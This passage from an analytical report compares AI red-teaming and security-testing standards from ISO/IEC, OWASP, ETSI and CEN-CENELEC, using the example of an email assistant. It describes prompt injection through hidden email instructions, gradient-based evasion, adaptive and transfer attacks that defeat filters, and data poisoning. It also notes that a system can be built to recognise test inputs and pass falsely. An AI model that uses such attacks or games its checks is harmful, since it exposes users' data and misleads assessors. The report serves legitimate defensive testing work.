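Part 7 of the series, TS 42119-7, is meant to cover red teaming. According to its registered scope in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, it will provide "technology-agnostic guidance" for all types of AI systems. It will define terms, help teams identify risks, objectives and routes of attack, and describe methods for planning and carrying out an assessment. It will also set out procedures for documenting and reporting findings, and recommend when in a system's life to carry out the assessment.

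The project is still at an early stage. ISO/IEC registered it on 15 April 2025 at stage 20.00, when a new project enters a committee's work programme. A published standard is at stage 60.60. In August 2026, DIN, the German standards institute, still listed the project as an AWI, or "approved work item".

The scope suggests two limits on what Part 7 can settle. It includes guidance and recommendations, whereas the scopes of Parts 2 and 8 also include requirements. The method also has to work equally well for image recognition and email assistants, so it can hardly specify what a malicious email should contain.

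The scope also aligns the methods with 29119 only "as appropriate". This caution is understandable because red teams often choose their next attack after seeing what the last one did, much as testers do in what the 29119 series calls exploratory testing. ISO/IEC classify exploratory testing as a practice rather than a test design technique because it doesn't itself provide a way to create test cases. A team can still plan such work, log it and report incidents, but it can't write all its test cases and expected results beforehand.

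The scope doesn't specify whether a red team should only find weaknesses or also measure them, or how much the team may focus on the model instead of the complete system.

How a red team should spend its time depends on whether it wants to find weaknesses or measure how well a system resists attack. A team that wants to find weaknesses follows up whatever looks promising and drops the rest. Suppose it sends the email assistant forty malicious emails and ten succeed, all using variations of one trick. The success rate is 25%, but the team has found only one weakness, and the rate depends mostly on how many variations it wrote. To measure resistance, the team would need to decide in advance which attacks to count and how often to repeat each one, which would leave less time to follow hunches.

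Measurement is still useful, though, because a customer comparing two products, or a developer checking whether a fix worked, needs more than a list of successful attacks. One compromise is to let the red team search freely and then repeat the attacks it found under fixed conditions. This would measure those attacks properly, but not any that the team missed.

The proposal for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* leans towards the narrower view. It describes red teaming as a dynamic process for identifying vulnerabilities, biases and potential misuse. It contrasts this with benchmarking, which scores a system against a predefined target or criterion.

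The choice between testing the model and testing the system depends partly on who can use the results. Hundreds of companies may build products on the same language model, and all can learn something from one good test of it. From a test of the complete email assistant, the bank would learn much more about the product it wants to buy, but little about a competitor's assistant with different tools. Part 7's scope refers to AI systems, which seems to favour testing the whole system. TS 42119-2 already treats model testing and system testing as separate levels, so the working group could ask for both and require each report to state which one it covers.

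### Part 8 and ISO/IEC 27090

Part 8, TS 42119-8, will cover the quality of systems that take text prompts and generate text, and it counts safety as part of quality. Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reports that Singapore proposed it with a focus on benchmarking and red teaming. Like Part 7, on which it builds, the project is at stage 20.00, although ISO/IEC note that a working group has prepared a draft. The proposal aims for consistent, reproducible assessments with comparable results, but it excludes specific quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts. Comparable results will be hard to achieve without such details. If one company uses 50 prompts and another 5,000, a common method won't make their results comparable unless both report the number. The proposal also limits red teaming to attacks through prompts and excludes data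 poisoning, so it wouldn't cover someone who retrains the email filter on bad examples.

ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, has got much further. ISO/IEC published it as an international standard on 14 October 2026, four years after work began. ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026) aims to inform organisations about the consequences of such threats and how to detect and mitigate them. According to an independent description, ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each. An annex maps attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets they affect. The standard is therefore closer to a catalogue of attacks and defences than to a test procedure. ISO27001security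 criticises it for largely disregarding accidents, design flaws and insiders. For an adversarial tester, the neglect of insiders matters most, because an employee who can change an email filter's settings can let an email through without having to fool the filter.

### OWASP's testing guides

OWASP released version 1.0 of its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* in January 2025. The guide defines red teaming of generative AI as a structured method that combines human expertise with automation and AI tools to find gaps in user safety, operator security, trust and performance. It covers biased, toxic and false outputs as well as attacks.

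The guide's quick-start procedure has eight steps. A company sets objectives and picks the applications to test first, usually those critical to the business or those that handle sensitive data. It assembles a team of AI engineers and security experts, with specialists in ethics or compliance if possible. The team works out how attackers might exploit the chosen applications, then tests every layer of them, beginning with basic tools for prompts and filters. It records each weakness along with steps to fix it, then discusses which tactics worked. Finally, it retests after repairs and at regular intervals.

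Most of this would look familiar to someone trained on 29119. The main addition is the division of testing into four areas, for which OWASP provides separate checklists:

- Model evaluation looks for weaknesses in the model itself, such as toxic or biased output.
- Implementation testing examines the prompts, filters and other guardrails around the model.
- System testing covers the whole application, including its storage, programming interfaces and connections to other software.
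- Runtime testing examines how users or outside agents might manipulate the model during operation.

The four areas help testers locate a fault. In the email assistant, the language model may follow hidden instructions, the filter may miss them, the mail program may load an image from the attacker's server, and a user may approve a suspicious message without reading it. Each fault has a different remedy, and a team that only sent prompts to the model would find just the first fault.

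The guide also has an appendix on metrics, and OWASP advises companies to create a core set of them for monitoring risk. OWASP expects testers to move from recording single breaches towards using statistical thresholds and continuous monitoring. It acknowledges that this is difficult, because if a model is accurate a little over 90% of the time, testers need some way to tell its ordinary mistakes from damage done by an attacker.

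OWASP describes the guide as a "high-level, introductory primer" and left practical procedures to later publications, some of which now exist. OWASP's project page, *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, lists a *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* with an eight-phase method. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, the first phase is planning and scoping, in which a team defines its objectives, brings together the necessary skills and sets rules.

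OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, released in November 2025, is organised around individual tests. Its repository begins with threat modelling, then groups the numbered tests into four layers: application, model, infrastructure and data. AITG-APP-01 covers direct prompt injection, AITG-APP-02 indirect prompt injection, and AITG-APP-03 leaks of sensitive data. HackerNoobTips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1* lists evasion (AITG-MOD-01) and poisoned training sets (AITG-MOD-03) among the model-layer tests.

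The guide's layers and numbered tests make it easy to fit into existing work. *OWASP AI Testing Guide Explained*, by the security training company Practical DevSecOps, suggests testing for poisoned data before training, scanning code during development, running tests such as AITG-APP-01 before release, and monitoring for evasion afterwards. The email company could assign each test to a team and a date, and the bank could ask for results by test number.

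OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* tells testers of AI agents to define minimum coverage in advance: which layers they will test, how deeply, and with how many attacks. Their report should also list every category of threat they didn't test, because "coverage gaps are findings". The bank would learn much more from such a report than from a list of passed tests. The AI Exchange also recommends combining AI red teaming with conventional application testing, since the server that provides an agent's tools may have ordinary security flaws.

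### The email assistant under both procedures

Suppose the company follows the 29119 process to test whether a hidden instruction can make the assistant send confidential mail to an outsider. Its plan could look like this:

| Step | What the company does | What it has to decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Ranks the theft of mail as the highest risk and chooses to test the whole product | Which attackers to consider and how likely they are |
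| Design | Writes 60 emails, with five wordings for each combination of three hiding places and four goals | Whether a capable attacker would write emails like these |
| Prepare | Sets up a mailbox with invented secrets, the real filter and an outside address that it controls | How closely the setup must match the product on sale |
| Execute | Sends each email five times and logs the filter's verdict, tool calls and web requests | How often to repeat, and whether to rewrite emails that fail |
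| Report incidents | Records each successful email with the versions of the model and filter | Whether ten variations on one trick are one incident or ten |
| Close | Reports the weaknesses that remain and any tests it cancelled | How much remaining risk is acceptable |

The emails cover all twelve combinations of hiding place and goal in the design, so the company can truthfully report 100% coverage, but only of its own list. If the three hiding places are white text, an attachment and a quoted reply, the figure doesn't cover an attacker who puts the instruction in the sender's name. For the attachment limit, the tester could tell from the rule itself which cases mattered. Here the tester has to guess, and how informative the 300 test runs are depends on how good that guess is.

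A tester who starts from AITG-APP-02 instead already has the central idea of the attack and can reuse the fake invoice with the hidden instruction to forward a password. They plant an invented password, one that appears nowhere else, in the test mailbox. Then they ask the assistant to summarize the day's mail and watch the outside address and any web requests the mail program makes.

If the invented password appears outside the system, the attack clearly worked. Practical DevSecOps describes a similar criterion for leaks of training data, which are proven when particular tokens appear in the model's output. If every attack fails, that is weak evidence that the system is secure, no better than a ticked row in a catalogue.

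For this reason, "passed AITG-APP-02" means little unless the company reports which emails it sent, how many, and whether the filter was on. If the filter blocked every email, none reached the language model, and the company learned nothing about what would happen if an attacker found wording that the filter misses. Running AITG-MOD-01 against the filter would help the company find out.

The 29119 process works well for recording the version, the setup, the cancelled tests and the reason for stopping, but it supplies no attacks. OWASP's test supplies an attack and a useful way to recognise success, but leaves the tester to decide how far to pursue the attack. The company could sensibly use both by putting OWASP's numbered tests into the design step of a 29119 plan. It would still have to choose the number and quality of the attacks and the pass mark, and those choices can easily change the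 result from a pass to a failure.

The bank can read OWASP's red-teaming guide for free, and its licence allows anyone to copy and adapt it with credit. ISO/IEC's TS 42119-2 costs 167.40 euros from one reseller. To check a claim of conformance, the bank would also need 29119-2 and 29119-3, which contain most of the requirements. DIN sells the final draft of 27090 from 233.60 euros, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's text. A bank can afford these prices, but an independent researcher who wants to compare a dozen standards may not be able to, and the copyright notice prevents a buyer from posting the text for others to check. Outsiders therefore have to rely on free samples, scope statements and second-hand descriptions, and can easily miss a weak or a good test method in the pages they haven't paid for.

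## Security requirements: ETSI's baseline standard and related European work

EN 304 223 is only sixteen pages long, is free to download and contains real requirements, so the bank would find it easier to write into a contract than most of the documents described so far. According to Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, the standard began as a code of practice on AI security that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology developed from guidelines by the British and American cybersecurity agencies. ETSI then turned the code into a technical specification and finally a European Standard. Hall, who works for the department, describes the standard's requirements as "clear, testable", which is much truer of some provisions than of others.

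### Principles and roles

ETSI's baseline standard organizes 13 principles by stage of an AI system's life. Principles 1 to 4 cover design: training staff in AI security, designing for security as well as performance, assessing threats, and keeping humans responsible. Principles 5 to 9 cover development: tracking assets, securing infrastructure, securing the supply chain, documenting data and prompts, and testing. Principle 10 covers what users need to know at deployment, Principles 11 and 12 cover updates and monitoring, and Principle 13 covers the disposal of data and models. Under each principle, ETSI lists numbered provisions that use "shall" or "should".

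The provisions assign most duties to three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System Operators deploy it in their own infrastructure or maintain it. Data Custodians control the permissions and integrity of the data. One organisation can have several of these roles. ETSI also defines End-users and "affected entities", but the standard gives them few duties.

The email company is a Developer, because it trained the filter and built an application around a language model. If the bank installs the assistant in its own mail system, the bank becomes a System Operator and must test the assistant before deployment, with the company's support. If the company hosts the assistant and the bank's staff only log in, the company probably has both roles. The bank and the company should agree on their roles before they sign a contract, or each may assume that the other is doing the testing.

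EN 304 223 is voluntary, and the Estonian edition of ETSI's standard lists "None" under directives or regulations.

### The testing provisions

Principle 9, "Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation", has six provisions:

| Provision | Who | Verb | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.5-1 | Developers | Shall | Ensure that all released models, applications and systems have gone through testing as part of a security assessment |
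| 5.2.5-2 | System Operators | Shall | Test the system before deployment, with support from Developers |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Both | Should | Use independent security testers with relevant skills |
| 5.2.5-3 | Developers | Should | Share their findings with System Operators |
| 5.2.5-4 | Developers | Should | Check that outputs don't let operators or users reverse engineer secret parts of the model or its training data |
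| 5.2.5-4.1 | Developers | Should | Check that outputs don't give operators or users unintended influence over the system |

Beyond the bare duty to test, everything about who tests, what they look for and who sees the results is a recommendation.

The weak wording of 5.2.5-3 could be the biggest problem for the bank, because the company can conform to the standard and still keep its test report to itself. Provision 5.1.3-2 limits the damage by requiring Developers to tell System Operators about any threats they have identified but can't resolve. The company would therefore have to tell the bank that some injected emails still get through, but not how many it tried.

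Provision 5.2.5-4.1 comes close to describing prompt injection, but it concerns the influence of operators and users. In the fake-invoice attack, the attacker is an outsider who sent an email. A tester who followed the wording literally would look for employees manipulating the assistant and miss this kind of attack.

Provision 5.1.2-2 covers attacks by outsiders. It requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that they design and implement AI systems "to withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which clearly includes a malicious email. The provision works better as a duty to design carefully than as a test that a product can pass or fail, because it sets no limit on what a system must withstand. Taken literally, one successful email out of a million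 would breach it, and probably no assistant on the market could comply. ETSI can't have meant that, since it acknowledges in provision 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite controls.

ETSI's rules for retesting are stricter for some changes than for others. Under 5.4.1-2, Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again, but ETSI doesn't define "major". Developers and System Operators shall re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use (5.2.3-3), and they shall repeat their threat modelling to address risks from a new setting or configuration option (5.1.3-1.1). So if the email company replaces its bought language model with another supplier's, it has to evaluate the new one, although ETSI doesn't specify which evaluations to run. The standard only recommends new tests if the company retrains its own filter,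 even though that may be the more dangerous change, because someone with a few accounts could easily poison the filter.

The ETSI standard does not mention red teams, adaptive attacks or an attacker's budget. It addresses the volume of attacks only as something to defend against. Developers who offer outside customers an API (an interface through which other programs can use the model) shall apply controls against attacks that come through it, for example limits on the rate of access (5.2.2-2). A tester could use such a limit to work out how many attempts a real attacker would get in a day, but no provision requires or recommends this.

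HackerOne, which sells AI red teaming, interprets the standard more broadly. Its policy counsel, Woolslayer, writes in *Europe's New AI Security Standard* that ETSI calls for evaluating how systems behave under adversarial or unexpected conditions, including manipulation and attempts to extract sensitive information. The article also presents AI red teaming as an ongoing responsibility. No single provision of the standard calls for this evaluation. Woolslayer seems to have combined the duty to design systems that withstand attacks with the recommendations on checking outputs.

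This is reasonable advice, since it's hard to see how a developer could know that a filter withstands attacks without attacking it, but it overstates what the standard requires. A company could conform without hiring a red team by supporting its claim with a design review, a threat model and a test using published attack emails. Woolslayer also presents it as a requirement that major updates be treated as new releases, but the verb in 5.4.1-2 is "should". A customer who relied on the article might wrongly believe that every conforming supplier retests after each major update.

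### Four example systems

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) shows what testing under these provisions could look like. ETSI wrote it for the earlier technical specification, whose provisions have the same numbers and almost the same wording as these. For each provision, the guide names the threats, suggests measures and applies them to four invented systems.

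The first is a chatbot that an organisation builds on another company's language model, such as one a hospital uses to give general health advice and schedule appointments. The second is a fraud detector that a software company makes by further training an openly available classification model on financial transactions. The third is a technology company's own model for text, audio and images, which it sells access to. The fourth is a language model for legal work that a small organisation develops and releases openly.

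The examples for Principle 9 are considerably more concrete than the provisions:

| System | What to test before release | Penetration tests and red teaming | Tests before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | OWASP's Top 10, especially instructions hidden in uploaded PDFs | Add such threats to the annual penetration test | Automated tests with common Top 10 attack patterns |
| Fraud detector | Evasion, and the security of the application and platform | Inputs designed to bypass the detection algorithms | Evasion attacks on the model |
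| Commercial language model | Robustness, data extraction, bias and jailbreaks | Red-team exercises with specialists from several fields | Evaluation suites and red-team exercises |
| Open language model | The same, with a published summary | A small internal red team plus outside volunteers | Community tests of early versions |

The email assistant's filter is a classifier, like the fraud detector, and its language model comes from a supplier, like the chatbot's. A hidden instruction in a PDF works much like one in an email, so the company could reuse the PDF test almost unchanged.

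The fraud example comes closest to an adaptive attack, because the tester designs inputs to get past a particular detector. The automated chatbot tests are nearer to a fixed test set. In another example, testers simulate prompt injections against the chatbot, and its developers then adjust the prompt templates and input checks. The example doesn't include new attacks on the changed chatbot. If the email company stopped there, it would know that the old emails no longer worked, but not whether a slightly different one would.

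In one unusually informative example of sharing results, the fraud company tells its customers that the system rejects fewer evasion attacks when a transaction involves a vendor the user has already paid legitimately. A customer can act on this, perhaps by adding a manual check. The equivalent for the bank would be a warning that the filter misses more malicious emails from senders the user already knows.

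The guide also makes the duty to withstand attacks easier to check. ETSI suggests that developers document each security control in the design and link it to specific test cases. An assessor could then start with a threat, such as a hidden instruction to forward a password, find the control meant to stop it, and look up the test of that control. If the control, the test, or the link between them is missing, the assessor has a specific gap to ask about. The guide gives less help with Provision 5.2.5-4.1, which concerns the evaluation of outputs. The examples under that provision are mostly safeguards, such as guardrails and rate limits, rather than ways to find out whether those safeguards work.

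ETSI leaves the frequency of testing to judgement, explaining that "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. If the company retrained its filter every week, an annual penetration test would cover one version in 52.

These examples are optional. ETSI describes them as non-exhaustive and allows other solutions, which is sensible when the same provisions apply to a giant supplier of language models and a rural development organisation. But ETSI also excludes how to verify conformity from the guide's scope. Even if the company shows the bank that it followed the chatbot example, the bank has no official way to decide whether it followed the example well enough.

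### Nineteen attack techniques and when to stop

The guide refers readers to ETSI's 2024 technical report *Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066) for the technical side of testing. The report covers individual machine-learning components but not their integration with the rest of a system. It would help the email company test its filter, but not check whether an email that passes the filter can reach the sending tool.

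The report compares nineteen named attack techniques, citing papers published between 2013 and 2020, mostly about image classifiers. Twelve of the techniques require full knowledge of the model. Many of these twelve use the model's gradient, which measures how its error would change if each part of the input changed slightly.

The Fast Gradient Sign Method shows the idea in its simplest form. Take an image x with the correct label y. The attacker calculates the gradient of the model's error J, then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the error:

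x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

This takes one step, while a related method, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient each time and keeping the total change within a limit. The Carlini/Wagner attack searches for a very small change that still produces the wrong label.

ETSI grades each technique on its computational efficiency, its query efficiency and the quality of the examples it produces. The Fast Gradient Sign Method rates high on both kinds of efficiency but low on quality, while the Carlini/Wagner attack rates low on both and very high on quality. A tester with one afternoon might therefore start with the Fast Gradient Sign Method, but a demanding test justifies the extra computing time for Carlini/Wagner. The grades are relative, and a tester can't work out from them how many queries to allow.

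"Quality" here mainly means how close the altered input stays to the original, which can be measured in several ways. If an attacker changes one pixel by 30 units and another by 40, the L0 distance is 2, because two pixels changed. The L2 distance is √(30² + 40²) = 50, and the L∞ distance, the largest single change, is 40. The choice of measure matters because a limit on one can permit changes that a limit on another would rule out.

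The other seven techniques work without knowledge of the model's internals. Some estimate the gradient from the model's outputs for many slightly different inputs, and others search by trial and error. ETSI also lists a general approach in which the attacker trains a substitute model, develops attacks using full knowledge of its internals, and tries them on the real target.

Only part of this carries over to email. A word can't be increased by 2%, so testers of a text filter have to replace words or characters and find another way to judge whether the message keeps its meaning. None of the nineteen techniques is designed for prompt injection, where the malicious email doesn't have to resemble a harmless one. The July 2024 edition is version 1.1.1. In May 2025, ETSI still cited this report as a reference for testing chatbots and language models as well as fraud detectors.

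The 2024 report also considers how to tell when a tester has done enough. A common measure in conventional software testing, the share of a program's code that the tests run, is almost useless for a neural network because nearly every input runs the same code. ETSI instead presents measures based on neurons, the small units in the network that pass numbers to each other. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen level. Finer versions divide each neuron's normal range into sections and count how many the tests reach. "Surprise adequacy" measures how much the network's response to a test input differs from its responses to the training data.

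These measures can reveal that a test set exercises only a small part of a network, but it is doubtful that high coverage indicates much about security. ETSI's own list of references includes a 2019 paper by Dong and colleagues, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. Measuring coverage also requires access to the network's neurons. The email company has that access to its own filter, but customers who rent a language model through an API normally don't.

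ETSI uses measures of robustness to decide when testing can stop. One is the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how quickly a model's output can change as its input changes. Suppose a filter scores "harmful" 0.6 points above "harmless" for an email, and the gap can't shrink by more than 3 points per unit of change to the input. Then no change smaller than 0.6 / 3 = 0.2 units can reverse the decision, and a tester who knew this could stop looking for smaller attacks on that email. But the constant is hard to calculate for a large network. A safe upper limit may be so high that the guarantee covers only trivial changes, and an estimate from samples doesn't provide a guarantee.

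The report warns that testers need to ensure a system isn't designed to recognise the adversarial examples in a test and bypass its normal operation to pass. This warning applies to any AI test. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests. An email company could do it by storing the text of every published attack email and blocking exact copies. Its filter would get a perfect score on a test that used those emails but would miss reworded versions.

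ETSI nevertheless considers building a database of adversarial samples justifiable. Attacks often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another with a different architecture or training set. A shared collection would therefore save testers a lot of work, although old samples can make a new defence look stronger than it is. A dishonest vendor could also use the collection to prepare for the test. An assessor could reduce this risk by keeping part of the collection private and replacing samples that leak.

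### Newer European work

ETSI's technical report *Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (TR 104 159, January 2026) covers many subjects, including copyright, misinformation and deepfakes, and gives red teaming about half a page. It describes red teaming as dynamic because evaluators can adjust their prompts based on the results and focus on a type of harm that looks promising to probe. This is closer to adaptive testing than anything in EN 304 223, but it is only a description in a technical report, and it is more about getting a model to produce harmful content than about hijacking an application.

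ETSI acknowledges several drawbacks of red teaming. Human reviewers and automated classifiers both misjudge outputs, a controlled exercise doesn't fully replicate real use, and even extensive red teaming can't find every vulnerability. Teams' results are also difficult to compare because each team uses different attacks for different models. This is a serious problem for conformity assessment, where two products with the same certificate are supposed to have met the same standard.

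CEN and CENELEC, the other two European standardisation organisations, may produce more detailed testing requirements. Their joint committee on AI submitted a draft standard, prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, for public enquiry on 7 May 2026. Its catalogue entry lists January 2027 as the publication date, and the draft is marked as subject to change without notice. The Commission requested the standard to support Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, so the final version could become a harmonised standard.

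The draft's clause on verification and testing has headings for life-cycle triggers, poisoning resistance, the choice of relevant adversarial attacks, test design, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red-team testing and acceptance criteria. Several of these correspond to parts of a complete test description that EN 304 223 does not specify. No heading in the draft refers to the attacker's budget, and none in the testing clause refers to prompt injection, although the draft defines its direct and indirect forms.

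The testing clause may not give much detail. It takes up about four pages, and its subclauses on red-team testing and acceptance criteria both start on page 39, as does the next clause, so the criteria must take up less than a page. CEN-CENELEC also allow providers to use alternative measures where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, if they justify this in their documentation. This makes sense because many techniques are still immature, but it gives assessors one more judgement to make.

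The draft mainly covers high-risk systems, and an ordinary email assistant probably isn't one. The company could still apply the standard voluntarily, since the draft permits its use for other systems.

### What an assessor could check

In a conformity assessment, the company can assess itself and declare the result, the bank can send its own staff, or either can hire an outside assessor. All three approaches would benefit from a shared definition of sufficient evidence. EN 304 223 refers readers to TS 104 216 for guidance on evaluating and validating systems against its provisions. In January 2026, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British trade association techUK, described that specification as still in development. Its usefulness will depend largely on whether it specifies tests or only lists the records an assessor should request.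 Hall expects conformity assessment to help the standard spread "without unnecessary burden", which suggests that extensive red teaming of every product is unlikely.

Suppose the bank sends an assessor to the email company with only the standard as a guide. Some provisions take minutes to check. The assessor looks for a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities (5.2.2-4) and asks the company for its threat model, its asset inventory and its own evaluation of the language model it bought.

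The most useful check concerns permissions. The assistant may have only the permissions it needs on other systems, and the company shall assess the risks of those permissions (5.1.2-6). The assessor can list everything the sending tool can do and compare the list with the product's purpose. The assessor can then order the tool to write to an unconfirmed address, as in the test that assumes an injection has already worked. For chatbots, the guide similarly suggests listing the planned integrations with their permissions and asking a security specialist what harm they could do.

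Testing records are harder to assess. The company may hand over a single page saying it completed security testing before release and found no critical problems. That could be enough for provision 5.2.5-1. No provision explicitly requires the company to record which attacks it tried, how many times, or with what success. An assessor could criticise the page as inadequate but would struggle to call it a failure to conform. The bank could address this by also asking for test documentation under ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3.

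The duty to withstand attacks is even harder to assess, even if the assessor runs their own tests. Suppose the assessor sends 200 malicious emails and one extracts the invented password. The company can argue that ETSI accepts some remaining risk and that a 0.5% success rate for attacks is a good result, while the bank can argue that the assistant didn't withstand the attack. The standard's text doesn't settle the dispute. Some other security standards rate the attacker a product has to resist by skill, time and equipment, but EN 304 223 has no such scale. Even if all 200 emails had failed, the test would be too small to rule out a success rate of 1%.

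For now, the bank can use its contract to cover some of what the standard doesn't. The contract could make the recommendations on independent testers, shared findings and retesting compulsory, require the company to describe its attacks in full, and define a major update. Woolslayer's suggested triggers for new tests are new model versions, new tools and connectors, major changes to guardrails or policies, and new workflows in which the AI acts as an agent. A large bank has the bargaining power to insist on all this, but a small firm that buys the same assistant on standard terms will probably get whatever testing the company has decided to do.

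## Attacks adapted to the defence

The bank could receive complete test records and still learn little about the email assistant if the testers took every attack from a list written before the filter existed. A real attacker whose email gets blocked will usually try something else. When testers do the same, their attacks sometimes succeed more than 90% of the time against defences that had stopped nearly every attack on a fixed list.

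### What makes an attack adaptive

In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack for the particular defence being tested and revises it based on what fails. For example, a tester at the email company might read how the filter works, write an email to get past it, and rewrite the email each time it is blocked until it gets through. A tester who sends the same fifty published emails to every assistant on the market is using a fixed test set, even if some of them get through.

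*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines adaptive attackers as those who "explicitly modify their attack strategy to counter a defense's design", but adds that these attackers spend considerable resources. Keeping effort out of the definition is clearer, because a tester can adapt an attack in an afternoon or spend a month running attacks that are not adapted to the defence.

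People also use "adaptive" loosely for other properties, such as being automated or new. An automated attack can fail to be adaptive, and Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers often run a published attack program without adjusting it to the defence. A person can adapt an attack without any tools. A new attack can also ignore the defence completely, and an adaptive attack can use existing ideas. Nasr and colleagues got their results by applying such ideas carefully.

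The term "adaptive" is more confusing when applied to attacks that take several messages. Vassilev and colleagues call Crescendo, a jailbreak that develops over a conversation, a "multi-turn adaptive attack". Crescendo responds to the model's replies, but a tester could use the same procedure against every product. Under the definition used here, it is adaptive only if the tester also reworks it for the defence.

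White-box access is a separate matter because it concerns only what attackers know. A tester with full access to the filter can still run a standard attack unchanged, and an outsider who sees only whether the password arrived can revise the next email in response. NIST blurs this distinction by including adaptive attacks in its definition of white-box.

### Borderline cases

Some programs rewrite each refused prompt and try again, without information about the defence and without having been designed against it. *Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents* (2026) presents such a tool, AutoDojo, whose only feedback is whether each attack succeeded, and classes it as adaptive. Nasr and colleagues don't count general-purpose attack programs as adaptive if researchers run them unchanged.

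One of their results concerns MELON, a defence that runs an agent a second time with a different request and compares the actions from the two runs. An automated attack succeeded against it 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge. It seems reasonable to count the attack without this knowledge as adaptation by trial and error, provided the testers report that the attacker knew nothing about the defence. Otherwise a reader will assume that they tried harder to exploit the defence's design than they did.

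An attack transferred from another model is adaptive only if the attacker used the target to develop it. Vassilev and colleagues describe transfer attacks in which researchers query the target to train a substitute model, and others in which they never query it. In one example, which is similar to the email assistant, researchers trained a copy of the model behind Proofpoint's email protection and used what they learned from it to evade the real system.

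Attacks borrowed from tests of other models can also make a strong product look more secure than it is. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports on a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. If a company borrows attacks developed on a weak model and all of them fail, that is little evidence that its product is secure.

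A test set refreshed every quarter is also a borderline case. Gray Swan, the company that hosted the contest, plans quarterly updates from new competitions with new scenarios and the latest models. Participants adapt their attacks to the models in the competition, so for an email filter that wasn't included, the attacks would be new but not adapted. Refreshing the set does protect against vendors who block stored copies of the test emails, but the test would be adaptive only if the people writing the next edition had seen how this filter handled the last one.

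### Where the demand came from

Security engineers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works. Nasr and colleagues cite Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military cryptography for this assumption. In machine learning, the demand for adaptive attacks came from research on image classifiers, where people kept publishing defences that others soon broke.

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated images and published guidelines for evaluating such defences. A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that several other defences had hidden the gradient that standard attacks follow. The images that fooled the models still existed, and a modified attack could find them. In 2019 Carlini and others recommended adaptive attacks in their advice on evaluating defences.

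Tramèr and colleagues bypassed thirteen more defences in 2020. According to *Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents*, the developers of those thirteen had already tried adaptive attacks. A standard that only required developers to use adaptive attacks might therefore change less than its writers hoped. Developers may lack the skill to break their own product, and they have little reason to keep trying once it appears to work.

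Nasr and colleagues think researchers have largely forgotten these lessons since turning to language models. They consider current evaluations of defences worse in this respect than those of image classifiers a decade ago.

### What the standards and guides ask for

Vassilev and colleagues recount some of this history in their section on defences against evasion. They report that Tramèr's group favours designing adaptive attacks "rather than merely testing the defenses against well-known attacks", so NIST is passing on other researchers' advice here. The section is about predictive models, so the email company can apply it directly to the filter but has to work out for itself that the same reasoning applies to the language model.

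*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 article by NIST staff at CAISI (then called the US AI Safety Institute), is much plainer: "Evaluations need to be adaptive." It explains that testers should use attacks optimised for the system under test, because real attackers can look for a new system's particular weaknesses. It includes a worked example that a competent team could imitate, but it is a technical blog post that companies are not required to follow.

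The other publications mostly leave the choice to the tester:

| Document | What it contains on adaptation | Binding force | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy | Advice from Tramèr and colleagues on testing defences | Informs | Describes |
| CAISI's hijacking article | "Evaluations need to be adaptive" | Recommends, without formal status | Describes, with an example |
| MITRE ATLAS | A record of attackers' behaviour, without a test procedure | Informs | No rule for testers |
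| OWASP's lists and guides | Regular attack simulations and retests after repairs | Recommend | Name retesting |
| ISO/IEC 42119, Parts 7 and 8 | Plans for guidance on red teaming, which the Part 8 proposal calls dynamic | None yet | Not settled |
| EN 304 223 | No mention of adaptive attacks | Requires testing of some kind | Names testing |
| ETSI's guide, TR 104 128 | Inputs designed to bypass a fraud detector | Informs | One example |
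| ETSI's TR 104 159 | Evaluators who adjust their prompts after seeing results | Informs | Describes briefly |
| prEN 18282 | A heading on choosing relevant attacks | Draft | Not settled |

OWASP advises retesting after repairs but doesn't specify whether the company should resend the emails that got through before or write new ones for the repaired filter. Only writing new ones is adaptive, and a company under pressure to release will probably resend the old ones, since that takes minutes and usually gives a favourable result.

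The 29119 process also lets a team choose between adaptive attacks and a fixed list. The team can log adaptive attacks as exploratory testing, but a fixed list would equally meet the requirements in the pages of TS 42119-2 that are free to read.

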